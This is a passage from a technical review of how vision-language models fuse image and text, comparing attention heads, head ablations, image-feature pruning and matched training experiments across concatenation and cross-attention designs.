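To find out what these heads do, Golovanevsky and colleagues looked at which patches the heads attend to. In BLIP, head 0 in layer 3 performs what they call object detection. It connects a noun to the patches that show the object, and for an emotion word such as "anger", it attends to the mouth. Head 3 in layer 5 attends away from the object, which they call object suppression. Head 11 in layer 0 performs outlier suppression. It gives less attention to a few uninformative patches that most heads attend to strongly, and spreads its attention evenly over the rest.

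In LLaVA, all the universal heads the researchers examined performed outlier suppression. They conclude that cross-attention heads ground words in the image and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

### A noun in BLIP, a marker in LLaVA

The maps from the two models show attention from different kinds of token. In BLIP, they show attention from the correct answer in the question, such as "puppy", while in LLaVA they show attention from the marker that opens the answer. A head that links nouns to objects would produce a clear map for "puppy", but the marker doesn't name an object for it to link to.

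Golovanevsky and colleagues made this choice because patching LLaVA's heads at the answer word changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, compared with up to 0.4 at the marker. This shows that no single head at the answer word has much influence on LLaVA's choice, though some heads there may still attend to the puppy.

The analysis also leaves out the LLaVA heads most likely to find objects. Golovanevsky and colleagues drew maps for the heads that mattered under both kinds of change, but not for the 12 that mattered only when the photograph changed. All 12 are in layers 14 to 20, where other studies have since found heads that carry information about objects.

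Even identical heads could produce different attention maps in the two models, because every word in BLIP has to attend to some image patches, while a LLaVA head can put nearly all its weight on text.

The attention maps also don't fully support the names of the functions. Attention weights can't be negative, so a head that attends away from a puppy just passes on little information from those patches. To establish that the head suppresses the puppy, researchers would have to show that its output makes the word "puppy" less likely.

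BLIP and LLaVA also differ in much more than fusion. BLIP's text encoder is much smaller and lets words attend to later words as well as earlier ones, and a separate decoder writes the answer. LLaVA's heads were trained in a text-only model before they were used to process images, whereas BLIP's cross-attention heads have only ever processed images. This difference in training alone could make BLIP's heads look more specialised.

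### Three heads that can draw a box

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found attention heads that locate objects in ten concatenation models, including LLaVA-1.5 7B. They gave the models descriptions of objects from RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs in which each described object has a box around it. They recorded attention from the last token of the description, which in their example is a full stop rather than a noun.

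They looked for heads that attend strongly to the image and concentrate on one area. To measure concentration, they marked the patches with above-average attention and grouped those that touch each other. If group $i$ contains a share $P_i$ of the marked patches, the spatial entropy of the map is

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log P_i$$

The entropy is 0 for a single group and $\log 4$, about 1.39, for four equal groups. For each of 1,000 examples, Kang and colleagues listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those with enough attention to the image. They then kept the three heads that appeared on these lists most often.

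In LLaVA-1.5 7B, adding up the three heads' attention maps and drawing a box around the brightest area found the right object in 86.5% of RefCOCO validation examples. Shikra, a model of the same size trained to output boxes, scored 87.0%. LLaVA received no such training for this test.

Choosing heads only by how strongly they attended to the image worked poorly. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, the three heads chosen this way scored 23.9%, and the three chosen only by how concentrated their attention was scored 31.3%. Using both criteria raised the score to 87.2%.

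Kang and colleagues showed that an object's location can be read from three of LLaVA's self-attention heads. This contradicts the broad claim that LLaVA's self-attention heads don't connect text to the right part of the image. But the researchers did not test whether LLaVA uses those three heads to answer questions.

### Do the models need these heads?

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each head contributes when a model names the main object in a photograph. The study covers ten concatenation models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families.

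They first disabled one head at a time, by replacing its image keys and values with averages from 100 other photographs. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit in 80% of cases. They suspected that other heads made up for the missing one, so they disabled a random 75% of the heads at once and repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

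$$\hat\pi(x)=b+\sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is disabled, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted logit of the answer, and $\theta_n$ is the contribution of head $n$. This sum explained 77% to 92% of the variation in the logit, depending on the model.

The heads with large contributions were mostly in the middle and later layers. Their contributions did not correlate significantly with how strongly they attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little.

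Some of the important heads carry the object's identity. When Kim and colleagues applied the logit lens to head 22 in layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a photograph of a dog gave "dog", "fetch" and "water". When they kept only the most important heads and disabled image tokens, most of the tokens that mattered were on the object. So in the same model that Golovanevsky and colleagues studied, self-attention heads do take information from an object's patches and use it to name the object.

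The two studies seem to have found different heads. Kim and colleagues list the five most important heads for each of three photographs. The lists contain ten different heads, none of which is among the 21 universal heads that Golovanevsky and colleagues identified. Three photographs are too few to establish that the full sets differ, but they might, because a head has to matter on every task to count as universal, and Kim and colleagues found that many heads matter only for some kinds of object. For example, a head that helps to recognise dogs but not faces would not count as universal if one of the tasks involved faces.

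Kim and colleagues also found where the image information goes. LLaVA splits the marker that opens the answer into five tokens. When only three of these, including the one at the final position, could receive image information, 97.7% of the logit was preserved. The image information that reached the question tokens had almost no effect. This agrees with the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for recognition. It also shows that the marker's earlier tokens, which Salazar and colleagues did not patch, carry some of the information.

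### Masking twenty heads

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that concatenation models depend on a few heads in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*. They asked models to write the coordinates of a box around a described object and ranked the heads by how much the answer tokens attended to the correct area. They then set the output of the top 20 heads to zero. The table shows accuracy on RefCOCO.

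| Model | Intact | 20 random heads off | Top 20 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.2% | 86.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.1% |

The models still wrote valid boxes, but in the wrong places. The same heads mattered for other tasks too. Without them, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on a counting benchmark fell from 83.9% to 61.5%. LLaVA-NeXT 8B's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8% when Park and colleagues switched off heads they had identified in another model built on the same language model.

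Tests of single heads find little effect partly because Qwen2.5-VL can compensate for a few missing heads, though not for ten. Switching off the top head lowered accuracy by about one point, switching off the top five lowered it by seven, and switching off the top ten left it at 9.7%.

Setting a head's output to zero also removes any text information it carries, so the damage may not all come from losing the image. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) avoids this problem by blocking only the heads' attention to the image. Its main experiments used Qwen3-VL 8B.

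### Why studies choose different heads

Kadir and Sonntag compared 12 ways of choosing the 100 heads that attend most to the correct part of an image, varying the images, the question and the tokens whose attention they measured. Lists from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 heads in common. Changing the images left a median of 84 heads in common, changing the question left 55, and changing the tokens left 49.

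They then tested whether the model needed each group of heads. They blocked the heads' attention to a photograph, asked a four-option question about what it showed, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. To correct for general damage, they subtracted the fall measured with an unrelated photograph. Every row of the table except the last covers groups chosen using everyday photographs from the COCO dataset.

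| How Kadir and Sonntag chose the 100 heads | Fall in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Find the truck", attention from the question | 12.6 |
| "What is happening in the N-th panel", attention from the question | 3.6 |
| "Find the truck", attention from the last prompt token | −0.2 |
| "What is happening in the N-th panel", attention from the last prompt token | −0.2 |
| Most attention to the image as a whole | −0.2 |

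Attention from the last token, which Golovanevsky and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both examined in LLaVA, therefore identified heads that Qwen3-VL 8B did not need for this task. Blocking the most important group only at the question and answer options reduced the probability by 14.0 points, while blocking it only at the last position had no effect. This fits Salazar and colleagues' finding that listing the possible answers shifts recognition towards the text-mediated route. In Kim and colleagues' test, which gave no options, the image information went to the marker instead.

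The pattern doesn't hold for every model. In Qwen3.5 9B, one group of heads chosen by attention from the last token was about as necessary as the groups chosen by attention from the question. Results about heads in one concatenation model therefore may not apply to another, even within the same family.

Which heads matter also depends on the task, so a head that looks unimportant when the model describes an emotion may be essential when it draws a bounding box. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* finds little overlap between the heads needed to classify an object and those needed to locate it, though removing either group harms localisation. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports a similar division between locating one object and relating two.

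*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) used patching to identify heads that retrieve an object's features, and these heads attended mainly to the object the model was describing. The failure to find such heads in LLaVA is therefore not due to a general limitation of patching.

No one seems to have published a similar test of individual heads in Llama 3.2 Vision or another gated cross-attention model. Kim and colleagues' method should transfer well. The 11B model has 32 heads in each of its eight cross-attention layers, so there are only 256 to test. Blocking a whole image would leave the attention weights undefined, but this method replaces the image keys and values with averages, so the weights can still sum to one.

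### Trimming Llama's image features

The best evidence on how Llama's heads divide the image comes from work on making the model faster. Lee and colleagues' method, Trimmed Llama, removes image features that receive little attention, without retraining the model.

Lee and colleagues first plotted the attention from each text token to each image feature in Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. The plots show vertical stripes, which means that different text tokens attend to the same features. The stripes are in nearly the same places in every cross-attention layer. They conclude that the important features can be identified once, whatever the text query.

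Each row in the plots is a token in the prompt, so the plots show only that tokens within a prompt share a pattern. They don't show whether two different questions about the same image would produce the same pattern. Lee and colleagues also summed the attention from all the heads, which could hide a few heads whose attention depends on the question. In LLaVA, the average attention map looks noisy even though three of the heads locate objects well.

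Some stripes may mark features that supply little information. Even words like "the" have to attend to the image, and their attention could go to features whose value vectors add almost nothing. Comparing the size of each feature's contribution with the attention it receives would show whether Llama uses some features in this way.

Trimmed Llama lets the first cross-attention layer read the whole image. In that layer, each head selects the features that receive the most attention from the prompt as a whole. The later cross-attention layers receive every feature that at least one head selected:

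$$S=\bigcup_{h=1}^{32}\text{top}_k(h)$$

When each head selected 20% of the features, an average of 51.7% were selected by at least one head and so remained on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test of image understanding. If all 32 heads had selected the same features, only 20% would have remained. If each head had selected at random, independently of the others, $1-0.8^{32}$, or 99.9%, would have remained. The heads therefore select many of the same features, but some also select features that others do not.

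The agreement depends on the benchmark. With the same setting, 46.7% of the features remained on MMVP, which uses pairs of images that CLIP has trouble telling apart, and 61.6% remained on LLaVA-Bench, which asks for open-ended answers. So the choice of features varies with the image, the prompt or both.

Removing about half of the features hardly affected accuracy. The 11B model's score on SEED-Bench fell from 72.6 to 72.1, and the 90B model's fell from 76.3 to 75.4 with 51.0% of the features kept. Removing more features lowered accuracy further, and the 11B model scored 62.3 with 14.2% kept.

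Llama's first cross-attention layer still receives the whole image, and in the 11B model that layer may supply a lot of visual information. These results therefore don't show that Llama could answer equally well without ever receiving the other half of the image.

### Selection or redundancy?

Lee and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones that ignore attention. One keeps every other feature, and the other keeps a random half. For Trimmed Llama, the table gives for each benchmark the setting that kept closest to half of the features.

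| Benchmark | All features | Trimmed Llama | Every other feature | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 72.6 | 72.1 (51.7% kept) | 71.8 | 67.0 |
| MME | 1685.9 | 1682.8 (53.7% kept) | 1627.7 | 1537.1 |
| MMVP | 46.7 | 47.3 (46.7% kept) | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 88.3 | 88.3 (49.1% kept) | 85.9 | 83.2 |

On SEED-Bench, Trimmed Llama scored 5.1 points higher than a baseline that kept a random half of the image features. Keeping every other feature scored 4.8 points higher than the same baseline, so most of the benefit came from covering the image evenly rather than from finding the right features.

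This suggests that neighbouring features are largely redundant. Keeping every other feature leaves a neighbour beside almost every missing patch, while keeping a random half leaves larger gaps, with about one patch in eight missing along with the patches on both sides of it. Patches also exchange information in the vision encoder, so a remaining patch can represent some of what its missing neighbour showed.

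Selection matters more on MME, which covers a range of perception and reasoning tasks, and on LLaVA-Bench. Spreading the patches evenly accounts for 62% of Trimmed Llama's advantage over the random half on MME and about half on LLaVA-Bench. An open-ended answer may need a detail that covers only a few patches, which a fixed pattern can miss. The MMVP scores are too close to support any conclusion, since the two methods differ by only two of the benchmark's 150 question pairs.

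Keeping half of the features may not strictly test whether it matters which ones are kept. Lee and colleagues report no evenly spaced baseline for their deeper cuts. Keeping every seventh feature would provide one, leaving about 14%, close to their smallest setting. If Trimmed Llama's 62.3 on SEED-Bench were well above that baseline, it would mean that selecting by attention finds features that the model needs, but if the scores were close, coverage would still explain most of the result.

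### Which image tokens does LLaVA need?

Researchers have also developed attention-based pruning methods for concatenation models, such as FastV, which removes half of the image tokens after the second layer. Kim and colleagues examine more closely why this can work, although they measured object naming rather than performance across benchmarks.

They disabled a random 75% of LLaVA's image tokens, again 10,000 times per photograph, and estimated how much each token contributed to the answer. Only some of the tokens on the object and a few in the background mattered. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the correlation between a token's contribution and the attention it received was 0.70, so attention explains about half of the variation in contribution ($0.70^2=0.49$). Many tokens with high attention were unnecessary.

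A pruning method would probably do worse than this correlation suggests, because it has to choose tokens without knowing which heads and text tokens are important. Kim and colleagues already knew which ones were important and gave more weight to their attention.

Results for both designs show that the model can do without much of the image and that attention helps find the useful parts. They can't show which design has more redundancy, because half of Llama's features are still more than LLaVA's full set of image tokens. The tasks also differ, and Kim and colleagues did not compare their important tokens with an evenly spaced selection. Running that baseline in LLaVA at the same percentages and on the same benchmarks would make the comparison much more useful.

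### Why pruning rules don't transfer unchanged

Lee and colleagues say that methods for concatenation models don't apply directly to Llama, because the relationship between its image features and text is not causal. In LLaVA, the causal mask lets the first patch receive attention from 575 later patches, while the last patch can receive it only from text. A rule that counts all incoming attention may therefore favour patches near the top of the image because of their position. A rule for Llama has to rank image features by the text's attention alone.

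Removing image tokens also affects LLaVA and Llama differently. By the time a pruning method drops a patch from LLaVA, other image tokens may have copied some of its information, and they can still pass it to the text tokens. In Llama, any information the text tokens haven't already received from a dropped feature is lost unless the vision encoder had spread it to other features.

Removing patches, like knocking them out, shifts their attention weight entirely to other patches in Llama, but partly to text in LLaVA. Removing patches that receive high attention but carry little information could therefore be more disruptive in Llama, because every word would then draw more from the remaining patches.

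Pruning image features can also save less computation in Llama, because only the cross-attention layers use them. When Lee and colleagues kept 50.9% of the features, the 11B model's time to its first answer token fell by 4.1% for a single prompt and by 19.7% for a batch of 32.

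## Does the fusion design itself cause the differences?

Comparing released models can't show whether the fusion design causes the differences, because LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision differ in nearly every component. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL share a fusion design, yet they differ about as visibly as either does from Llama. Researchers who trained both designs from the same parts on the same data found small gaps on most benchmarks and larger ones on charts, infographics and documents. But those experiments compared scores, and no one seems to have examined the internal workings of models matched this way.

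### What else differs?

The table covers the three models that Saporita and colleagues compared. Its details come from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5; Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025); and Meta's publications, including *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B |
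|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion design | Token concatenation | Token concatenation | Cross-attention |
| Language model | Vicuna, 40 layers | Qwen2.5, 28 layers | Llama 3.1, 32 text layers |
| Vision encoder | CLIP | 32 layers, trained from scratch | 40 layers, 850 million weights |
| Vectors per image | 576 | 144 at 336 × 336 pixels, 1,156 at 952 × 952 | 1,601 to 6,404 |
| Main training data | 558,000 image–text pairs | About 4.1 trillion tokens | About 6 billion image–text pairs |
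| Instruction tuning | 665,000 examples | Alibaba's own mixture | Meta's own mixture |
| Language model trained on images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vision encoder trained further | No | Yes | Yes |

Any of these could change how a model processes an image. Qwen2.5-VL merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one token before the language model starts. In 28 of its encoder's 32 layers, patches attend only within small windows, so distant patches have fewer chances to exchange information.

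Instruction tuning can also affect the measurements. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 for short answers with prompts that explicitly request a single word or phrase. The first token of such an answer is usually a content word such as "brown", while a model that answers in full sentences may begin with "The". A knockout experiment that follows only the first token would then measure different things in the two models.

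Several experiments show how much these factors can change scores when the fusion design stays the same. Adding GQA to LLaVA-1.5's training data raised its GQA score from 51.4 to 62.0. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) reports that replacing Llama 1 with Mistral, a language model of the same size, in a cross-attention design raised scores by 5.1 points on average. Replacing a CLIP encoder with the newer SigLIP added 3.3 points, although this also raised the image resolution.

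The number of image vectors matters most for fine detail. In a concatenation model, Böhle and colleagues used a Q-Former to cut the image tokens from 1,156 to 128. The average score on charts and documents fell by 11.5 points, but the score on general questions fell by only 2.8.

These are all differences in scores, but the language model may also affect where visual processing happens. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) examined nine models built on four families of language model and found that the layers containing attention heads that reliably focus on image tokens varied from model to model. A difference in depth between LLaVA and Llama could therefore come from their language models, Vicuna and Llama 3.1, rather than from how the image enters.

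### Llama is not the odd one out

If the fusion design caused the differences that Saporita and colleagues found, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL should resemble each other and Llama should differ from both. None of the four properties below follows this pattern.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text starts to take in the image | Earliest layers | Middle layers | First cross-attention layers |
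| Stages of fusion | Two | One | One |
| Blocking the final position's attention to itself | Almost no effect | Strong effect in the earliest layers | Almost no effect |
| Direct reading of the image in late layers, when captioning | Declines | Continues | Continues |

Llama resembles LLaVA in starting early and in how small a role the final position's attention to itself plays. It resembles Qwen2.5-VL in the other two rows. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, which both concatenate image tokens, differ from each other in every row.

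This is weak evidence against an effect of the design. When three models differ on a property that takes two values, one of them is the odd one out. If chance decided which one, it would be a model other than Llama all four times with probability $(2/3)^4$, about 20%. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that cross-attention causes these particular differences.

### One language model trained both ways

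Böhle and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison. They trained two versions of the text-only model Helium1 to process images, one with each design. Both versions used Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder and the same public datasets. In both, the researchers trained the whole language model and the last four layers of the encoder.

In the cross-attention version, the new layers run beside the self-attention layers and start with copies of their weights. The concatenation version needs more memory, so Böhle and colleagues had to train it on shorter sequences. They used more sequences in each training step, which kept the amount of data about equal.

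| Benchmark | What it tests | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Charts | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| OCRBench | Reading text | 745 | 722 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| AI2D | School science diagrams | 64.6 | 66.2 |
| GQA | Objects and relations | 54.0 | 54.3 |
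| MME | Perception and reasoning | 1676 | 1731 |

Cross-attention scored 1.5% lower than concatenation on average, with each benchmark's difference calculated as a percentage of the concatenation score. It did worst by comparison on infographics and charts, and scored slightly higher on the last three benchmarks. Böhle and colleagues report a single score for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training.

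Scores differ much less between the two designs than between cross-attention models with different training. mPLUG-Owl3, an earlier cross-attention model also built on a 2-billion-weight language model, scored 48.5 on ChartQA and 48.2 on DocVQA. The concatenation version of Helium1 scored more than 30 points higher on each, and comparing only these two models would make cross-attention look responsible for the whole gap.

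Higher resolution didn't remove the difference. Böhle and colleagues tested both versions with four limits on image size, and concatenation led on InfographicVQA by 3.1 to 5.6 points across them. Concatenation seems to help with crowded graphics, possibly because it updates image states. When Böhle and colleagues added these updates to a cross-attention model, its scores on documents and charts rose.

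### Does cross-attention need its extra weights?

The two versions of Helium1 differ in size because the cross-attention layers add their own weights. Böhle and colleagues also trained a version whose cross-attention layers share the matrices of the self-attention layers. Another version replaces every second self-attention layer with a cross-attention layer instead of adding new layers.

Both of these versions scored about 4.5% below concatenation on average, three times the gap for the standard cross-attention version. The extra weights and layers therefore seem to make up for part of what cross-attention lacks. The gap between the designs is small when they use the same training data, but larger when they have the same number of weights.

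A further test varied how many layers let the text attend to the image. The average score over three groups of benchmarks was 68.1 when a cross-attention layer ran beside every self-attention layer, 66.4 when cross-attention replaced every second self-attention layer, and 65.3 when it replaced every fourth. Replacing every fourth layer instead of every second keeps more text-to-text attention but halves the number of layers that attend to the image, and the score still dropped. So attending to the image less often probably lowers the score in itself, which matters for Llama 3.2 Vision, where only one layer in five attends to the image.

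Letting the cross-attention layers attend to recent text as well as the image narrowed their score gap with concatenation only slightly, from 1.5% to 1.3%. Joint attention therefore didn't explain concatenation's advantage in this test.

### Converting a finished model

Böhle and colleagues also converted Qwen2.5-VL 3B to cross-attention. They froze its language model, removed the image tokens from its input, and trained only the new cross-attention layers and the last four encoder layers. The converted model scored 6.8% lower on average than the original.

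Scores on most benchmarks changed moderately. ChartQA fell from 83.1 to 80.3 and DocVQA from 92.4 to 87.0. But InfographicVQA fell from 75.1 to 57.4, and without that benchmark the average loss would be 4.7%.

This experiment is a poorer test of the fusion design than the Helium1 pair. Alibaba had trained the original language model to use image tokens in its input sequence, and the frozen layers could not adapt to cross-attention. The new layers were also trained on far less data than the original model. With Helium1, where both versions could adapt, the drop on InfographicVQA was only 3.5 points, so much of the 17.7-point drop here probably comes from converting a trained model rather than from the fusion design.

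The result does show that a language model trained for one design can work with the other. Its text layers can use visual information from added cross-attention layers, even though they were trained to get it from image tokens.

### Freezing the language model can reverse the ranking

Laurençon and colleagues compared the two designs in 2024 while developing Idefics2, an open vision-language model from Hugging Face. They trained both on the same amount of data and averaged the results of four benchmarks, which covered general questions, text in photographs, outside knowledge and captions.

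| Language model and vision encoder | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 60.3 | 66.7 |
| Adapted with LoRA | 69.5 | 67.3 |

LoRA is a cheap way to adapt a trained model. It leaves each original matrix $W$ frozen and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds:

$$W'=W+BA$$

Laurençon and colleagues used adaptation because training all the weights of the concatenation version directly was unstable. Adaptation raised the concatenation score by 9.2 points and the cross-attention score by only 0.6, which put concatenation ahead.

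*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) offers an explanation for why cross-attention does better when the language model is frozen. Inserting a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer adds about 25% more weights, so the model can learn a lot while the original weights stay frozen. With concatenation, all the learning has to happen before the image enters the language model, so the projector and the module that condenses the image must produce vectors that the unchanged text layers can already use. *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found cross-attention clearly better in a small comparison with a frozen language model.

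Concatenation can now produce strong results with a frozen language model, at least when the model is very large. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a frozen text-only model with 743 billion weights scored 71.4% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, using a trained adapter with about 50 million weights. Knowledge that the language model already has also helps with such questions, so this result doesn't show that a frozen model would do equally well on dense documents.

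LLaVA and Llama differ in both their fusion design and their choice about freezing, so comparing them cannot distinguish an effect of cross-attention from an effect of freezing.

### NVIDIA's three versions

In *NVLM*, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the designs at a much larger scale. They built three models on Qwen2-72B, with the same frozen vision encoder and collection of training data. One uses concatenation, and one uses ten gated cross-attention layers. The third is a hybrid that puts a small version of the whole image into the sequence and uses cross-attention for the detailed tiles.

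The last column gives the cross-attention model's scores when Dai and colleagues kept its language model frozen.

| Benchmark | Concatenation | Cross-attention | Hybrid | Cross-attention, frozen language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 65.2 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 60.6 |
| VQAv2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| ChartQA | 86.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 76.2 |
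| DocVQA | 92.6 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 76.4 |
| OCRBench | 853 | 828 | 831 | 722 |

On VQAv2, which tests ordinary photographs, neither the design nor the freezing made any real difference. On documents, the concatenation model scored almost ten points higher than the cross-attention model, and the hybrid scored about as low as the cross-attention model. This suggests that the lower scores are related to how the detailed tiles enter the model.

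Cross-attention models do not always score those ten points lower. Dai and colleagues also list a DocVQA score of 92.2 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vision, which uses cross-attention and a frozen language model. That nearly equals the score of their own concatenation model. Meta trained its vision encoder, supplied features from several of the encoder's layers and inserted cross-attention twice as often, and any of these choices might have made up the difference.

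The NVIDIA models aren't exactly matched either. During instruction tuning, the concatenation and cross-attention models processed the same number of examples, about 5.1 million, but the cross-attention model had twice the batch size and five times the peak learning rate.

Dai and colleagues also found that the resampler, which condenses the image and is associated with cross-attention models, can impair document reading by itself. They fine-tuned a small Flamingo model to transcribe documents, once with its resampler and once without, and only the version without it could memorise its training examples. Early cross-attention models may therefore have read documents badly because they condensed the image too much, which concatenation models can also do.

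### What do equal scores say about mechanisms?

When two designs score about the same, both can deliver enough visual information to answer the questions, and any ability that only one of them has can't matter much for the benchmark. For example, the cross-attention version of Helium1 answers GQA questions as well as the concatenation version, even though only the concatenation version exchanges information between image patches inside the language model.

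Two models with nearly equal scores may answer different questions correctly. The Helium1 models scored 54.0 and 54.3 on GQA, so the share of questions they both answered correctly could be anywhere from 8.3% ($54.0+54.3-100=8.3$) to 54%.

Even complete agreement between the two models would not show that they use the same mechanism, because one could use the direct route and the other the text-mediated route. This is a realistic possibility, because Qwen3-VL still recognises objects when Salazar and colleagues block the route it normally uses.

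Unequal scores don't show that the mechanisms differ, either. The concatenation version of Helium1 dropped from 87.2 to 75.2 on DocVQA when Böhle and colleagues reduced the maximum image size from 952 to 504 pixels on each side. The model was the same, and it may have used the same heads and layers to read a blurrier page. Similarly, a cross-attention model might read charts much as a concatenation model does but extract less detail.

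### The missing experiment

No interpretability study of a matched pair appears to exist, but the models for one are available. Böhle and colleagues released the concatenation model Helium1-VL-2B and the cross-attention model CASA-Helium1-VL-2B on their project page. They also released the converted Qwen2.5-VL.

Anyone who uses the Helium1 pair should first remeasure its accuracy, because the project page reports a wider gap between the two models than the paper does, with 81.6 against 73.4 on ChartQA and 61.8 against 48.6 on InfographicVQA. The released cross-attention model is about 7% behind over all nine benchmarks. Experiments on the pair should therefore use only questions that both models answer correctly.

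The most useful test would be to run Salazar and colleagues' patching experiment, which gives the image and the question tokens conflicting information, on both Helium1 models. If both followed the image when naming a shape and the question tokens when comparing positions, the fusion design would be an unlikely cause of any difference in route between LLaVA and Llama. If the two models differed, researchers would still need to know how much two training runs of the same design differ, which they could measure by training the concatenation version again with another random seed.

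The Qwen pair also has the same text-layer weights before and after the conversion, because Böhle and colleagues froze the language model. Researchers could therefore check whether a particular head that carries visual information from the question to the final position in the original model still does so when the information arrives through cross-attention.

The two designs must use different mechanisms to compare two images. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) studied how the concatenation models Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 match a point or an object across two pictures. The comparison relies on 16 to 32 attention heads through which the second image's tokens attend to the first image. Redistributing these heads' attention lowered accuracy by up to 32 points, compared with at most 7 for other heads. A cross-attention model with fixed image features cannot have such heads, so it has to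 compare the images through its text tokens.

The released Helium1 models may not be able to compare images well enough for this test, because their training data consists mainly of questions about single images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, models of every size failed to learn to compare images when their training data lacked examples of it. Researchers would probably have to train both versions on pairs of images first.
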